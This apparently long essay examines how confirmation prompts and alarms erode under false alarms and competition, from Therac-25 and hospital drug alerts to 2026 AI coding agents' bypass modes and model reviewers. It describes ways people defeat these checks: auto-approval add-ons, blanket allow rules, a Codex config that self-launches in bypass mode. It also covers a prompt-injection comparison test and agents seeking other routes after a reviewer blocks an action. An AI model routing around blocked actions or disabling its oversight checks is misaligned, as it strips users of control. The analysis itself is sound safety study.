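In 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, entered X-rays by mistake on a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software missed part of the change, and the patient received a fatal overdose. The same thing happened to another patient there a few weeks later. The earlier Therac-20 had the same programming error, but when users triggered it, the machine's hardware protections blew fuses and nobody received an overdose. This is unusually direct evidence that those protections still worked when the manufacturer removed them from the Therac-25.

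It is less clear why the manufacturer dropped the hardware interlocks. Leveson and Turner suggest that companies do this because they think interlocks aren't worth the expense or because they trust software too much. Competition could create the first motive, but a monopolist also likes to save money. The manufacturer belonged to the Canadian state but sold its machines commercially. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so there is only partial information about how the company developed the software and managed the work.

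Regulators in the United States and Canada pressed for changes, and in 1987 the company agreed to add independent hardware protection. Hospitals couldn't easily have judged the original decision to rely on software checks, because a software check and a hardware interlock look the same from the operator's console until one fails. In the first Tyler accident, the console displayed the warning "Malfunction 54", but the operator was used to frequent harmless faults and pressed a key to continue.

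## What happens to alerts and confirmations that are nearly always unnecessary?

People can learn to ignore a check after frequent false alarms, like those at the Tyler clinic, even where removing it would win no customers. Competition plays little part in the examples from hospitals and an oil rig, while makers of operating systems and cars face both false alarms and competitors.

### Drug warnings in hospitals

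Prescribing software may warn a doctor that a new drug could interact dangerously with another drug the patient takes. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 such alerts for inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them, or 92.2%. Published override rates for medication alerts range from 49% to 96%, according to *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*.

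The override rate is a poor estimate of the miss rate, because a doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did so, about 60% of the overrides followed the alert's advice. But a doctor in a hurry may pick whichever reason closes the window, so the true share could be much lower.

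Alerts can do good even when doctors override most of them. According to *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, dosing alerts for psychiatric drugs in one American hospital raised the share of prescriptions at the recommended dose from 19% to 29%, and tenfold dosing errors fell from 5% to 3%. At five seconds each, Medina's alerts took about ten hours of doctors' time in a year, which seems little given that doctors accepted 547 of them. The effect on attention may matter more. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding becomes a habit, so that doctors miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

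Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible reasons why doctors stop responding to alerts. Doctors may have too much to process, or they may have seen the same alert too often. Fewer alerts of any kind would address the first problem, and fewer repeats would address the second.

Some alerts keep working for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrow alert about common painkillers, for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66%. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and 96% for those who had not. This looks more like judgement than habit, since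 a patient who has already tolerated a drug may be at less risk.

Hospitals have tried to remove the useless alerts and keep the rest. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, doctors most disliked an alert telling them that pharmacists would not check a prescription because it had missed a deadline. The hospital kept that alert. It removed one that merely labelled a drug as "powerful" and another about prescribing many drugs at once, because it judged that dropping them carried minimal risk. Removing the most disliked alert instead would probably have been more dangerous.

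*Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* gives better evidence of what happens to the alerts that remain. Pharmacists screened the alerts and contacted a doctor only when one seemed to matter. Of 4,564 alerts, 1,070 led to a recommendation, so more than three-quarters never interrupted a doctor. After the hospital's rules began to take dose size into account in October 2020, the share of alerts that led to a recommendation rose from 28.5% to 32.0%, and doctors' acceptance of the recommendations rose from 61.5% to 72.2%. Other changes over the same period could have contributed, and screening takes pharmacists' time, but this check does seem better than the one it replaced.

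False alarms are enough to explain why doctors override alerts, and competition adds little to the explanation. In the United States, the federal government drove the spread of electronic records, including their alerts, by spending tens of billions of dollars. Suppliers do compete for hospitals' contracts, but a doctor who dislikes the alerts can't switch to another supplier's system for the next patient.

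### The alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) and the federal offshore drilling regulator investigated jointly. In July 2010 the rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told the inquiry that the general alarm, which should have warned the crew of fire or gas, was "inhibited". This setting usually leaves the sensors working but stops them from sounding the alarm automatically.

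According to Claims Journal (2010), Williams testified that managers didn't want false alarms to wake people "at three o'clock in the morning". PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reports that the alarm had been off for a year. Williams had told supervisors that it was off, and they replied that they had orders to leave it off.

The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed this. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it cited statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and an inspection that April which found no gas detectors inhibited except those under service. Both accounts could be true. The inspection covered the detectors, while Williams was describing the alarm they should have set off. The crew members may have heard an alarm that somebody sounded by hand.

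An alarm isn't strictly an action gate, because no action has to wait for it, but the managers faced a choice similar to the one gate owners face. They could have fixed whatever was causing the false alarms, or sent each alarm first to a person on watch and sounded it everywhere if that person didn't respond within a minute. If Williams was right, they chose to rely on somebody to sound it by hand, which is a worse check when gas is already spreading and the person on watch is busy.

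The only motive Williams gave in his testimony was to let people sleep. Transocean was working under contract to the oil company BP and competed with other firms for such contracts, but the crew of a state-owned rig would be just as tired of false alarms.

### Windows Vista's prompts

Microsoft's Windows Vista, released to consumers in January 2007, brought confirmation prompts to millions of people. Until then, most home computers had a single account with full administrative rights, so any program the user ran could change the whole system. Vista gave programs ordinary rights by default. When a program needed more, User Account Control (UAC) took over the screen and asked the user to approve. Taking over the screen prevented a malicious program from faking the prompt or the user's click.

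Users hated Windows Vista's confirmation prompts. Apple, whose Mac computers competed with Windows, ran a television advertisement in which a bodyguard interrupted a man playing the PC to ask whether to "cancel or allow" each thing he said. In *User Account Control*, a post on the engineering blog for Vista's successor, Windows 7, Fathi mentions a TV commercial among the criticisms and gives unusually detailed figures.

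| | Early months of Vista | By 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

The number of programs and tasks causing UAC prompts fell by 78%, largely because software makers rewrote programs that had been using administrative rights unnecessarily. Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains that the company designed the new type of account partly to encourage this. OSNews' *Rethinking User Account Control* concluded from the same figures that UAC was working as intended. Users lost time to the prompts, but their complaints pushed software makers to fix programs that users couldn't fix themselves. A prompt that stops no attack can therefore still be useful if it leads annoyed users to demand safer software.

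The fall in prompts per session is weaker evidence. Fathi points out that people install software and change settings more often when a computer is new, so some of the decline would have happened anyway. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts, and outside software makers could not reduce those.

The approval rate went up slightly as the prompts became rarer, so users' attention doesn't seem to have recovered. A high approval rate isn't necessarily bad, because users had probably just asked for most of the actions, and the earlier arithmetic of rare dangers applies to them too. A laboratory study at Microsoft is more worrying. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts that gave clearer information, such as where a file had come from, 83% could say why.

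Windows 7 merged some prompts. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* lists those for file operations and for installing programs from Microsoft's web browser, which had often prompted users twice for one download. Removing a duplicate prompt loses almost no protection. By default, Windows 7 would also stop prompting users who changed Windows settings themselves, though it would still prompt when a program tried to change the computer, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*. Computerworld reported that Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts.

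The new default relied on Windows being able to tell a user from a program imitating one. In early 2009 the blogger Long Zheng showed that a script could send keystrokes to the test version of Windows 7 and turn UAC off without a prompt, because UAC's own controls counted as a Windows setting. Microsoft then required approval for that change. Other Windows settings remained exempt under the default, so users who wanted Vista's fuller protection had to choose a stricter setting.

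Competition and false alarms both played a part in Microsoft's changes to the prompts. Apple's advertisement used the interruptions to promote a rival product, and customers could also stay with Windows XP, Microsoft's previous system. But Computerworld reports that Microsoft had already reduced the prompts before Vista's launch, when there was no finished product to mock. Fathi attributes the changes to complaints and data from users, which would have bothered a monopolist too. The clearer prompts and rewritten software were improvements, but the exemption for Windows settings gave up some protection to reduce interruptions. Microsoft's figures don't include the number of attacks that either version stopped.

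### Uber's one-second delay

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and discarded her previous positions each time, so it couldn't predict where she was going.

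The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. For the next second it did not brake, because Uber had designed it to pause, which the company called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to check that the danger was real and look for another path, and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. At more than 40 mph, the car covered about 60 feet during the pause, and nothing alerted the operator until it ended.

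Even after the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. This second rule is harder to defend, because braking late can still save a life by reducing the speed of impact. In an idealised calculation that assumes the brakes reach Uber's limit at once, braking when the software recognised the emergency would have slowed the car from 43 mph to under 20 mph by the time it reached her.

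The NTSB accepted that a brief pause could be technically reasonable in an experimental system that was bound to make mistakes, but objected that Uber had left so few other safeguards in place. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled them whenever its own system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

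The remaining protection was the operator. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one ready to take control and the other following the car's path on a laptop and recording unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A new tablet had made the recording easier, but the change also removed the colleague who might have noticed a distracted driver. The operator in Tempe looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, while her phone streamed a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

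Uber made each decision for a separate reason. It added the pause because of false alarms, disabled the Volvo system because of radar interference, and used a single operator because of the increase in test cars. This fits well with Rasmussen's account of backup protections, because losing one protection mattered less as long as the others still worked.

After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo so that both systems could stay on. It also shortened the pause in stages, then eliminated it, and reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, which made the problem easier, so we can't conclude that the pause had been unnecessary. But the new arrangement was clearly safer, and an engineering solution to the interference had been available.

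Uber gave false alarms as its reason for the pause, but production pressure better explains why there was only one operator. Streetsblog USA (2018) cites a report that Uber was hurrying to meet an internal goal of selling self-driving rides in Arizona by the end of the year. Uber had rivals in self-driving cars, so competition may have motivated the goal, but the NTSB's analysis attributes none of these decisions to a competitor.

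### Tesla's lane changes

In October 2018 Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot, which suggested lane changes on motorways. The driver had to confirm each one with the stalk beside the steering wheel. In the launch announcement, which Electrek reproduced, Tesla promised that future versions would let customers waive the confirmation.

That option arrived the following April. Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019) explains that, instead of using the stalk to confirm a lane change, the driver could receive a chime, an on-screen message or, in newer cars, a vibration, and could cancel the change before it happened. The car still had to detect hands on the wheel. Confirmation remained the default, according to the *Navigate on Autopilot* page of Tesla's owner's manual.

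When a driver isn't paying attention, a car that needs confirmation to change lanes stays in its lane, but one that changes lanes unless the driver cancels will move. The hands-on-wheel check reduces this danger, though a driver can hold the wheel without looking in the mirror.

Tesla said that the two versions offered "comparable levels of safety" when drivers used them properly. Its evidence included more than half a million miles driven without confirmation. With the earlier version, drivers had made about nine million suggested lane changes in 66 million miles, or one every seven miles. At that rate, half a million miles would include about 70,000 lane changes. Even if none of those had ended in an accident, the true accident rate could plausibly be as high as one in 23,000 lane changes. Tesla also didn't publish how often drivers had refused a suggested lane change because it was unsafe,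 which would have been the most useful figure.

An independent test a few weeks later showed why that figure would be useful. Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019) found that the car cut off other vehicles and passed them in ways that police officers said broke state laws. The test drivers often had to step in. The test didn't compare accident rates with and without confirmation, but it did show that many confirmations would have given drivers a chance to stop an unsafe or illegal lane change.

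The timing fits competition better here than in the other cases. Autoblog (2018) contrasted Tesla's required confirmation with BMW cars that changed lanes without it, and Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Autopilot Gains Lane-Changing, Nav Capabilities* noted that some competitors already offered automatic lane changes. Tesla cited customers' enthusiasm. But it had planned from the start to make confirmation optional, so it may have meant the stalk confirmation as a temporary precaution while it collected data. Rivals also did not all push Tesla toward fewer checks, since Consumer Reports rated Cadillac's Super Cruise best at keeping drivers engaged.

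### Tesla's attention prompts

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers on city streets as well as motorways. The driver must watch the road but, as Fortune (2025) notes, doesn't need to keep hands on the wheel. A camera in the cabin tracks the driver's eyes, and the car gives a warning if they stay off the road for too long. According to Electrek, continued inattention can switch the system off and add a "strike", and five strikes suspend the driver's use of it.

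Drivers call Tesla's steering-wheel alerts "nags", and some have asked its chief executive, Elon Musk, to remove them. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that Musk agreed with a user who wanted to drop them for anyone who had driven more than 10,000 miles with FSD. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, looked into the plan.

Ten thousand miles without a crash is weak evidence that a driver can do without warnings. Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, had one crash every 57,000 miles, about eight times the rate of average American drivers, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Even at that rate, about 84% of drivers would reach 10,000 miles without a crash, and they would have had all that time to get used to looking away.

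In December 2025 a Tesla owner asked whether the latest version of FSD allowed longer phone use while driving. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," as quoted in EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). Informal tests the next spring suggested that the warnings had become lenient in some conditions. In May 2026 Teslarati, a news site for Tesla owners, reported scrolling on a phone for about 80 seconds without a warning, enough time for a car to travel 1.3 miles at 60 mph.

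That test used a driving style called Standard. In the faster "Mad Max" style, the warnings came quickly, according to Tesletter's *Issue 412*. Matching warnings to the danger makes sense if the car can detect when little can go wrong, because it avoids tiring drivers with prompts they don't need. On a newer update in early June, Teslarati's tester received two warnings while adjusting the navigation and took them as a sign that Tesla was becoming stricter. Tesla listed better eye tracking among that update's changes, but the previous update already had it, according to Tesletter. One tester's drives can't establish how the system behaves for drivers in general.

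Drivers also defeat the camera, much as machine operators defeat a door switch with a spare tongue. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of the owner propped in front of the lens. The clips, 43 in all, came from a search by NBC News and show drivers sleeping or not paying attention. The videos don't show how common this is, but one owner who sleeps while the car drives explained that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

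That owner's reasoning is the strongest argument for fewer warnings, and it also shows the main danger of relying on that argument. As the software improves, a larger share of the warnings is unnecessary, while the driver becomes less ready for the ones that matter. Popa also reports that Tesla has encouraged drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked regulators about this in September 2026, because it offers the automated system to a driver the car has just flagged as unfit to supervise it.

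A camera that tracks the driver's eyes may be a better check than a sensor that detects hands on the wheel, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. In practice, that depends on how soon the camera system warns the driver and how easily the driver can fool it. The public record contains requests from users and promises from Musk, but no evidence that Tesla relaxed the warnings to match a rival. In November 2026 Tesla was advertising its driving system to older people as a way to keep their independence, but its terms still required every driver to watch the road.

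## How have AI agent products changed their confirmation prompts?

Tesla let drivers waive the confirmation for a lane change but still gave them a moment to cancel it. Makers of coding agents initially went further, offering a bypass mode with no confirmation. In 2026 they began adding models that review the agent's actions, and Anthropic and Cursor made this review the default.

### Prompts first, then ways to skip them

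In early 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, such as the `rm` that wiped a user's Mac). Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Google's coding agent, Antigravity, also asked before using outside tools or opening web addresses, according to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, an independent guide based on Google's documentation. Codex asked less often because its sandbox already let the agent do routine work without approval.

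These products also had bypass modes. Claude Code's command-line switch, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, has a warning in its name. OpenAI calls the equivalent in Codex "Full Access", and Google calls its version "Turbo". The coding tool Cursor has "Run Everything", GitHub's Copilot has "Allow All", and Amazon's Kiro has `trust-all-tools`.

Users who turn on a bypass mode only to avoid confirmation prompts can also lose the sandbox. Antigravity's default setting runs commands in a sandbox and asks the user before running one outside it. Its Turbo setting turns off the sandbox and gives the agent access to the whole file system. Full Access in Codex also has no enforced boundary.

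### Model reviewers arrive

Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a preview for Team plan customers. It reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). At launch, the company recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little harm. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and Anthropic narrowed its advice to say that people should still review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic had tested auto mode's reviewer for several months between launch and August, so the relaxed advice isn't in itself a sign of commercial pressure.

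At first, large companies and customers who use Claude through cloud providers had to opt in to auto mode in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's manual, it has been the built-in default for them too since version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) links version 2.1.246 to August 26 and version 2.1.322 to November 12, so if releases came at a steady rate, the switch happened around the start of October. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

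OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April. Trębacz and colleagues presented it as a third choice between frequent approvals and Full Access.

Cursor's *Run Modes* records that the company withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users on May 22 and introduced a model reviewer as the recommended default on May 29. New users can still get the old behaviour if they know to choose the "Allowlist" mode and leave the list empty.

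Google followed in mid-October with an automatic mode in Antigravity. GitHub made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot on October 26 (GitHub, 2026). Amazon announced its version, "Approve for me" in Kiro, on November 10 (Giri and Raina, 2026).

| Product | Bypass mode | Model reviewer | Released in 2026 | Is the reviewer the starting mode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | `bypassPermissions` | Auto mode | March 24 | Yes, from August 14 and later on every plan |
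| Codex (OpenAI) | Full Access | Auto-review | Late April | Not at launch |
| Cursor | Run Everything | Auto-review | May 29 | Yes, for new users |
| Antigravity (Google) | Turbo | Auto (Preview) | October 12 | No |
| Copilot (GitHub) | Allow All | Assisted permissions | October 26 | Only if an administrator chooses it |
| Kiro (Amazon) | `trust-all-tools` | Approve for me | November 10 | No |

All six products can still prompt a person, but mostly in uncertain cases or after repeated refusals. Copilot prompts the user about every request that isn't clearly safe. When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another approach, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Kiro also returns to manual approval after three blocked steps in a row. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials, or ten among the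 last 50 reviews. Someone who isn't watching could therefore miss a single blocked action, even though it may mean the agent has misunderstood the task.

Some changes added checks. Version 1.1.0 of Antigravity's command-line tool made the agent pause by default before writing to a file and show the proposed changes line by line, according to the release notes in *github google-antigravity/antigravity-cli 1.1.0*. When Google added automatic approval to the same tool in version 1.3.5, it kept the pause as the default. In October Cursor added an optional setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project.

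Copilot can now also approve finished work. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposal to merge their changes into the shared code, and many teams require somebody else to approve it. Since September 1, organisations have been able to count Copilot's approval towards this requirement, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new change cancels the approval. But if a team uses the option and requires only one approval, code could enter the shared version without any person reviewing it.

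Anthropic describes teams at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro that let agents work unattended and have engineers review the resulting pull requests. Removing earlier prompts is easier to defend when a person checks the work before it takes effect than when a model does the checking too.

### What users did about prompts they disliked

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed every command for a program such as Python or Node, which is nearly as broad. Both percentages appear to refer to all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

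Altogether, 62% of users had used bypass mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of Kiro's command-line sessions in a sample week began with all tools trusted. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls that week.

Staff at OpenAI did much the same when they allowed every command beginning with `python`. Trębacz and colleagues also found a configuration file that let Codex launch another copy of itself in bypass mode without a confirmation prompt.

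Some Antigravity users installed add-ons that click the approval buttons for them, so Antigravity registers approvals that no person has given. Agentpedia lists one that did this by altering the program's installed files. The add-ons can also click "Always Allow", which turns one approval into a standing permission. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, on Google's forum, x43 received advice to stop the prompts by giving the agent full access, letting it open any web address, and letting it run any command outside the sandbox, which would have removed nearly every check.

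*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at Nuro hated confirmation prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. Before auto mode came out, one engineer built a safer workaround, a small program that sent each proposed action to an AI model. The model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and the program sent sensitive ones to a person.

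Whether Claude Code's new default, auto mode, weakened the check on an agent's actions depends on how the user handled prompts before. Auto mode disables any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, so someone who had allowed all Python commands gained a check. A user who had been reading every prompt carefully got a model's judgement instead of their own, unless they switched back. Nearly half of users had written allow rules, most of them apparently broad, so many users gained a check.

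### Users who wanted to keep their prompts

Some Cursor users complained that the product didn't keep the mode they had chosen, Allowlist, which requires approval for any command not on a list. In the summer of 2026, the approval prompt included an "Enable Auto-review" box that was already ticked. Clicking "Run" without unticking it also changed the mode for all later commands. After Paul_Boudreaux (2026) complained about this in *Run mode not respected*, a Cursor representative called the box "an intentional nudge" and accepted that it wasn't clear enough about consent.

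In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* (2026), another user reported having to change the setting back at least ten times and wrote that a command run without approval had led to the deletion of a database. We can't tell from a forum post whether the reviewer approved that command or whether the user would have stopped it. But this user had chosen the prompts and, by their own account, watched the commands closely. For such a user, the box could accidentally remove a working check.

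A Cursor representative defended the design by saying that most people in Allowlist mode click "Run" every time without thinking, so the reviewer makes them safer. That may well be true, but the box appeared on the approval prompt, which people in Run Everything mode rarely see. The nudge therefore mainly reached people who still had an approval step and missed those without one, who had the most to gain from a reviewer.

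Anthropic's change had a similar limitation. It moved people to auto mode if they had never chosen a starting mode, but people who had chosen another mode, including bypass, got at most a one-time suggestion to switch. This respected their choice, but it left some of the least protected users in the same mode as before.

### Signs of competition

Agent makers advertise fewer prompts as a benefit. Anthropic states that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, and quotes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. Cursor promises longer runs and fewer interruptions at the start of *Auto-review Run Mode*.

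The 25% figure is weak evidence that removing prompts makes people more productive. Users chose whether to turn on auto mode, and those who did may already have been producing more. More pull requests may also mean smaller ones, or more work for reviewers. But the figure shows that Anthropic expects customers to care about productivity.

Kiro charges users for reviews, which gives them a financial reason to trust all tools instead. Anthropic removed that reason for many of its subscribers when it began covering the cost of its reviewer. Competition to lower the cost of a check can help keep it in use, as it did with brokers' order checks.

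In the post announcing its new default, Anthropic also compares Claude Code with its rival Codex. Anthropic commissioned an outside company to test both by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Code's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. The test used the same browser tools for both products instead of each company's own, and OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer. Anthropic was using the result to promote its safeguards as better than a rival's, so the comparison is evidence of competition, but not that competition weakens checks.

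Users sometimes mention rivals when they ask for fewer prompts. In *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), an Antigravity user who had already turned on Turbo complained that prompts still appeared, and asked Google for a way to skip them all, similar to Claude Code's switch. ("YOLO", short for "you only live once", is programmers' slang for running an agent without checks.) Antigravity's command-line tool now has a bypass switch with the same name as Claude Code's. This suggests that Google was copying its rival, but it doesn't show that the request had any influence.

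An Amazon employee who tried Kiro's reviewer before launch wrote that it "closes a major feature gap". This probably means a gap with rival products, though it may just mean that Kiro lacked something useful. The employee described a task that had needed 15 approvals for "basic things like `ls`", a command that lists the files in a folder, and now needed none. Removing those prompts barely reduces safety. Google's *Manage agent permissions* describes an agent for Android programmers that already approves `ls` without asking.

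All six makers released their reviewers within eight months, which is consistent with competition. Rivals were also copying each other's designs. *Auto Mode*, from the manual for Alibaba's Qwen Code, describes a similar reviewer and uses Claude Code's name, `acceptEdits`, for the rule that approves file edits. According to xAI's *Plan Mode*, users switch between modes with the same keys as in Claude Code, and the modes include "Auto" and "Always-approve".

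But technology may explain part of the timing. A reviewer has to be fast, cheap to run and good at judging context, and models that met these requirements became available to every maker at about the same time. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor tried models from several companies before choosing a small one that could reason well enough. Cursor's reviewer now runs on a Google model, with an Anthropic model as a backup, and Kiro's reviewer also uses an Anthropic model. Google and Anthropic therefore supply reviewer models for coding agents that compete with their own.

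### The makers' own explanation

The makers say they added reviewers because prompts were making people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues argue that friction led Codex users to switch to Full Access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they didn't understand. Giri and Raina give a similar account of Kiro, and Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading after enough prompts. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a software company, fatigue had been leading engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

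A maker worried about losing customers would have good reason to give the same explanation, and it comes mostly from company blogs that promote the new feature. But the figures on allow rules and bypass modes support it, as does the makers' choice of replacement. If they had only wanted to remove friction, they could have made bypass mode the default, which would have been cheaper than running a reviewer, but none of the six did.

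AI companies' own employees provide a comparison group, as the police garages did in New York, because they can't take their business elsewhere. Auto mode is still the default for all of Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. By the end of April, most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text the models processed, was in Auto-review mode. Nuro's engineer also built a reviewer for internal use, not for sale. People want fewer prompts even where no company is competing for them as customers.

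This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with the garages. Companies try new products on their own staff before selling them, so some of this internal use may have been preparation for the launch. AI company staff are also under pressure to release models before rivals do, so they may want fewer prompts.

On this evidence, fatigue and convenience probably explain why makers built model reviewers. Competition better explains the advertising, and it may have influenced the reviewers' price and how quickly they became the default. It's hard to be more precise without knowing what the makers discussed before each change.

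Internal documents could show why makers changed the prompts. A planning document that set the launch date to match a rival's release, or estimated how many customers the prompts were driving away, would support the competitive explanation. One that began with the number of sessions in bypass mode would support the makers' account. The date of each decision would also help, since a maker can't have copied a rival's feature before knowing about it.

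Anthropic changed its default for confirmation prompts for individual subscribers and small teams before larger companies, and Google doesn't offer Antigravity's automatic mode on business accounts. Competition could explain these differences, since makers who fear losing customers should remove prompts first for those who can leave most easily. But Anthropic said it was giving administrators time to review the change, and a large company may lose more from a mistake. A better test would compare two groups of customers who would lose about as much from a mistake, only one of which has a good alternative product.

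### Agents that browse, buy and send messages

A message sent or a payment made through a website is usually harder to undo than a file edit. In late 2026, some coding agents still asked a person for approval before going online, while others asked a model.

| Product and mode | Who approves web access | What else still goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Auto-review | The reviewer, for each new site | Permission to control other applications on the computer |
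| Copilot, assisted permissions | The reviewer, if the request is clearly safe | Any other request that isn't clearly safe |
| Cursor, Auto-review | The reviewer, when the agent fetches a page | Use of the browser, if the user turns on a separate protection |
| Antigravity, Auto | A person | Calls to outside tools and commands that seem risky |

Codex's check on web access is looser than before. OpenAI explains that a person used to approve each new site. Google kept Antigravity's web prompts when it automated approval of commands. It was stricter still with companies, for which web access for the agent's browser is off until an administrator enables it, according to Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*.

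Cursor also sells agents that run on a separate machine in the cloud and never ask for approval. The separation protects the files on the user's computer, but it wouldn't stop an agent from misusing an online account the user gave it access to.

None of these coding tools has a rule for purchases. They mostly sort actions by command, file, tool or website. OpenAI's list of actions that Auto-review checks includes opening a new website, but has no separate entry for pressing "buy" on a site that the reviewer has already approved. The agent might still ask first, because its training also affects its behavior. We therefore can't infer from coding tools whether shopping agents have dropped their confirmations since 2025, especially as makers may well be more cautious about payments than about file edits.

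Claude Code has a feature that could keep a person involved in payments. Agents often reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. A service can mark a tool it offers this way as requiring a response from the user, and Claude Code then won't approve it automatically in any mode, including bypass. If a payment company marked its tool like this, the confirmation requirement wouldn't depend on a user who is tired of prompts or a company selling the agent that wants to please that user.

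Some enthusiastic users of auto mode still require confirmation for messages or for work on production systems. An engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all coding work but approves each action when Claude comments on a colleague's pull request. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured the reviewer not to approve emails or chat messages. An engineer at Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent works on production systems. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical. But they kept some of these checks where a mistake would affect other people, even though users who bear only a small share of the loss should be most willing to drop checks there. A bad message also embarrasses the person whose name is on it, so these users may have felt they had enough to lose to keep the checks.

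## Did approval prompts stop dangerous actions, and do model reviewers do better?

Engineers who still approve messages and production changes by hand rely on a person to notice and refuse a bad action. In 2026, Anthropic tested how often people do this.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where an agent's permission prompts appeared as usual. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

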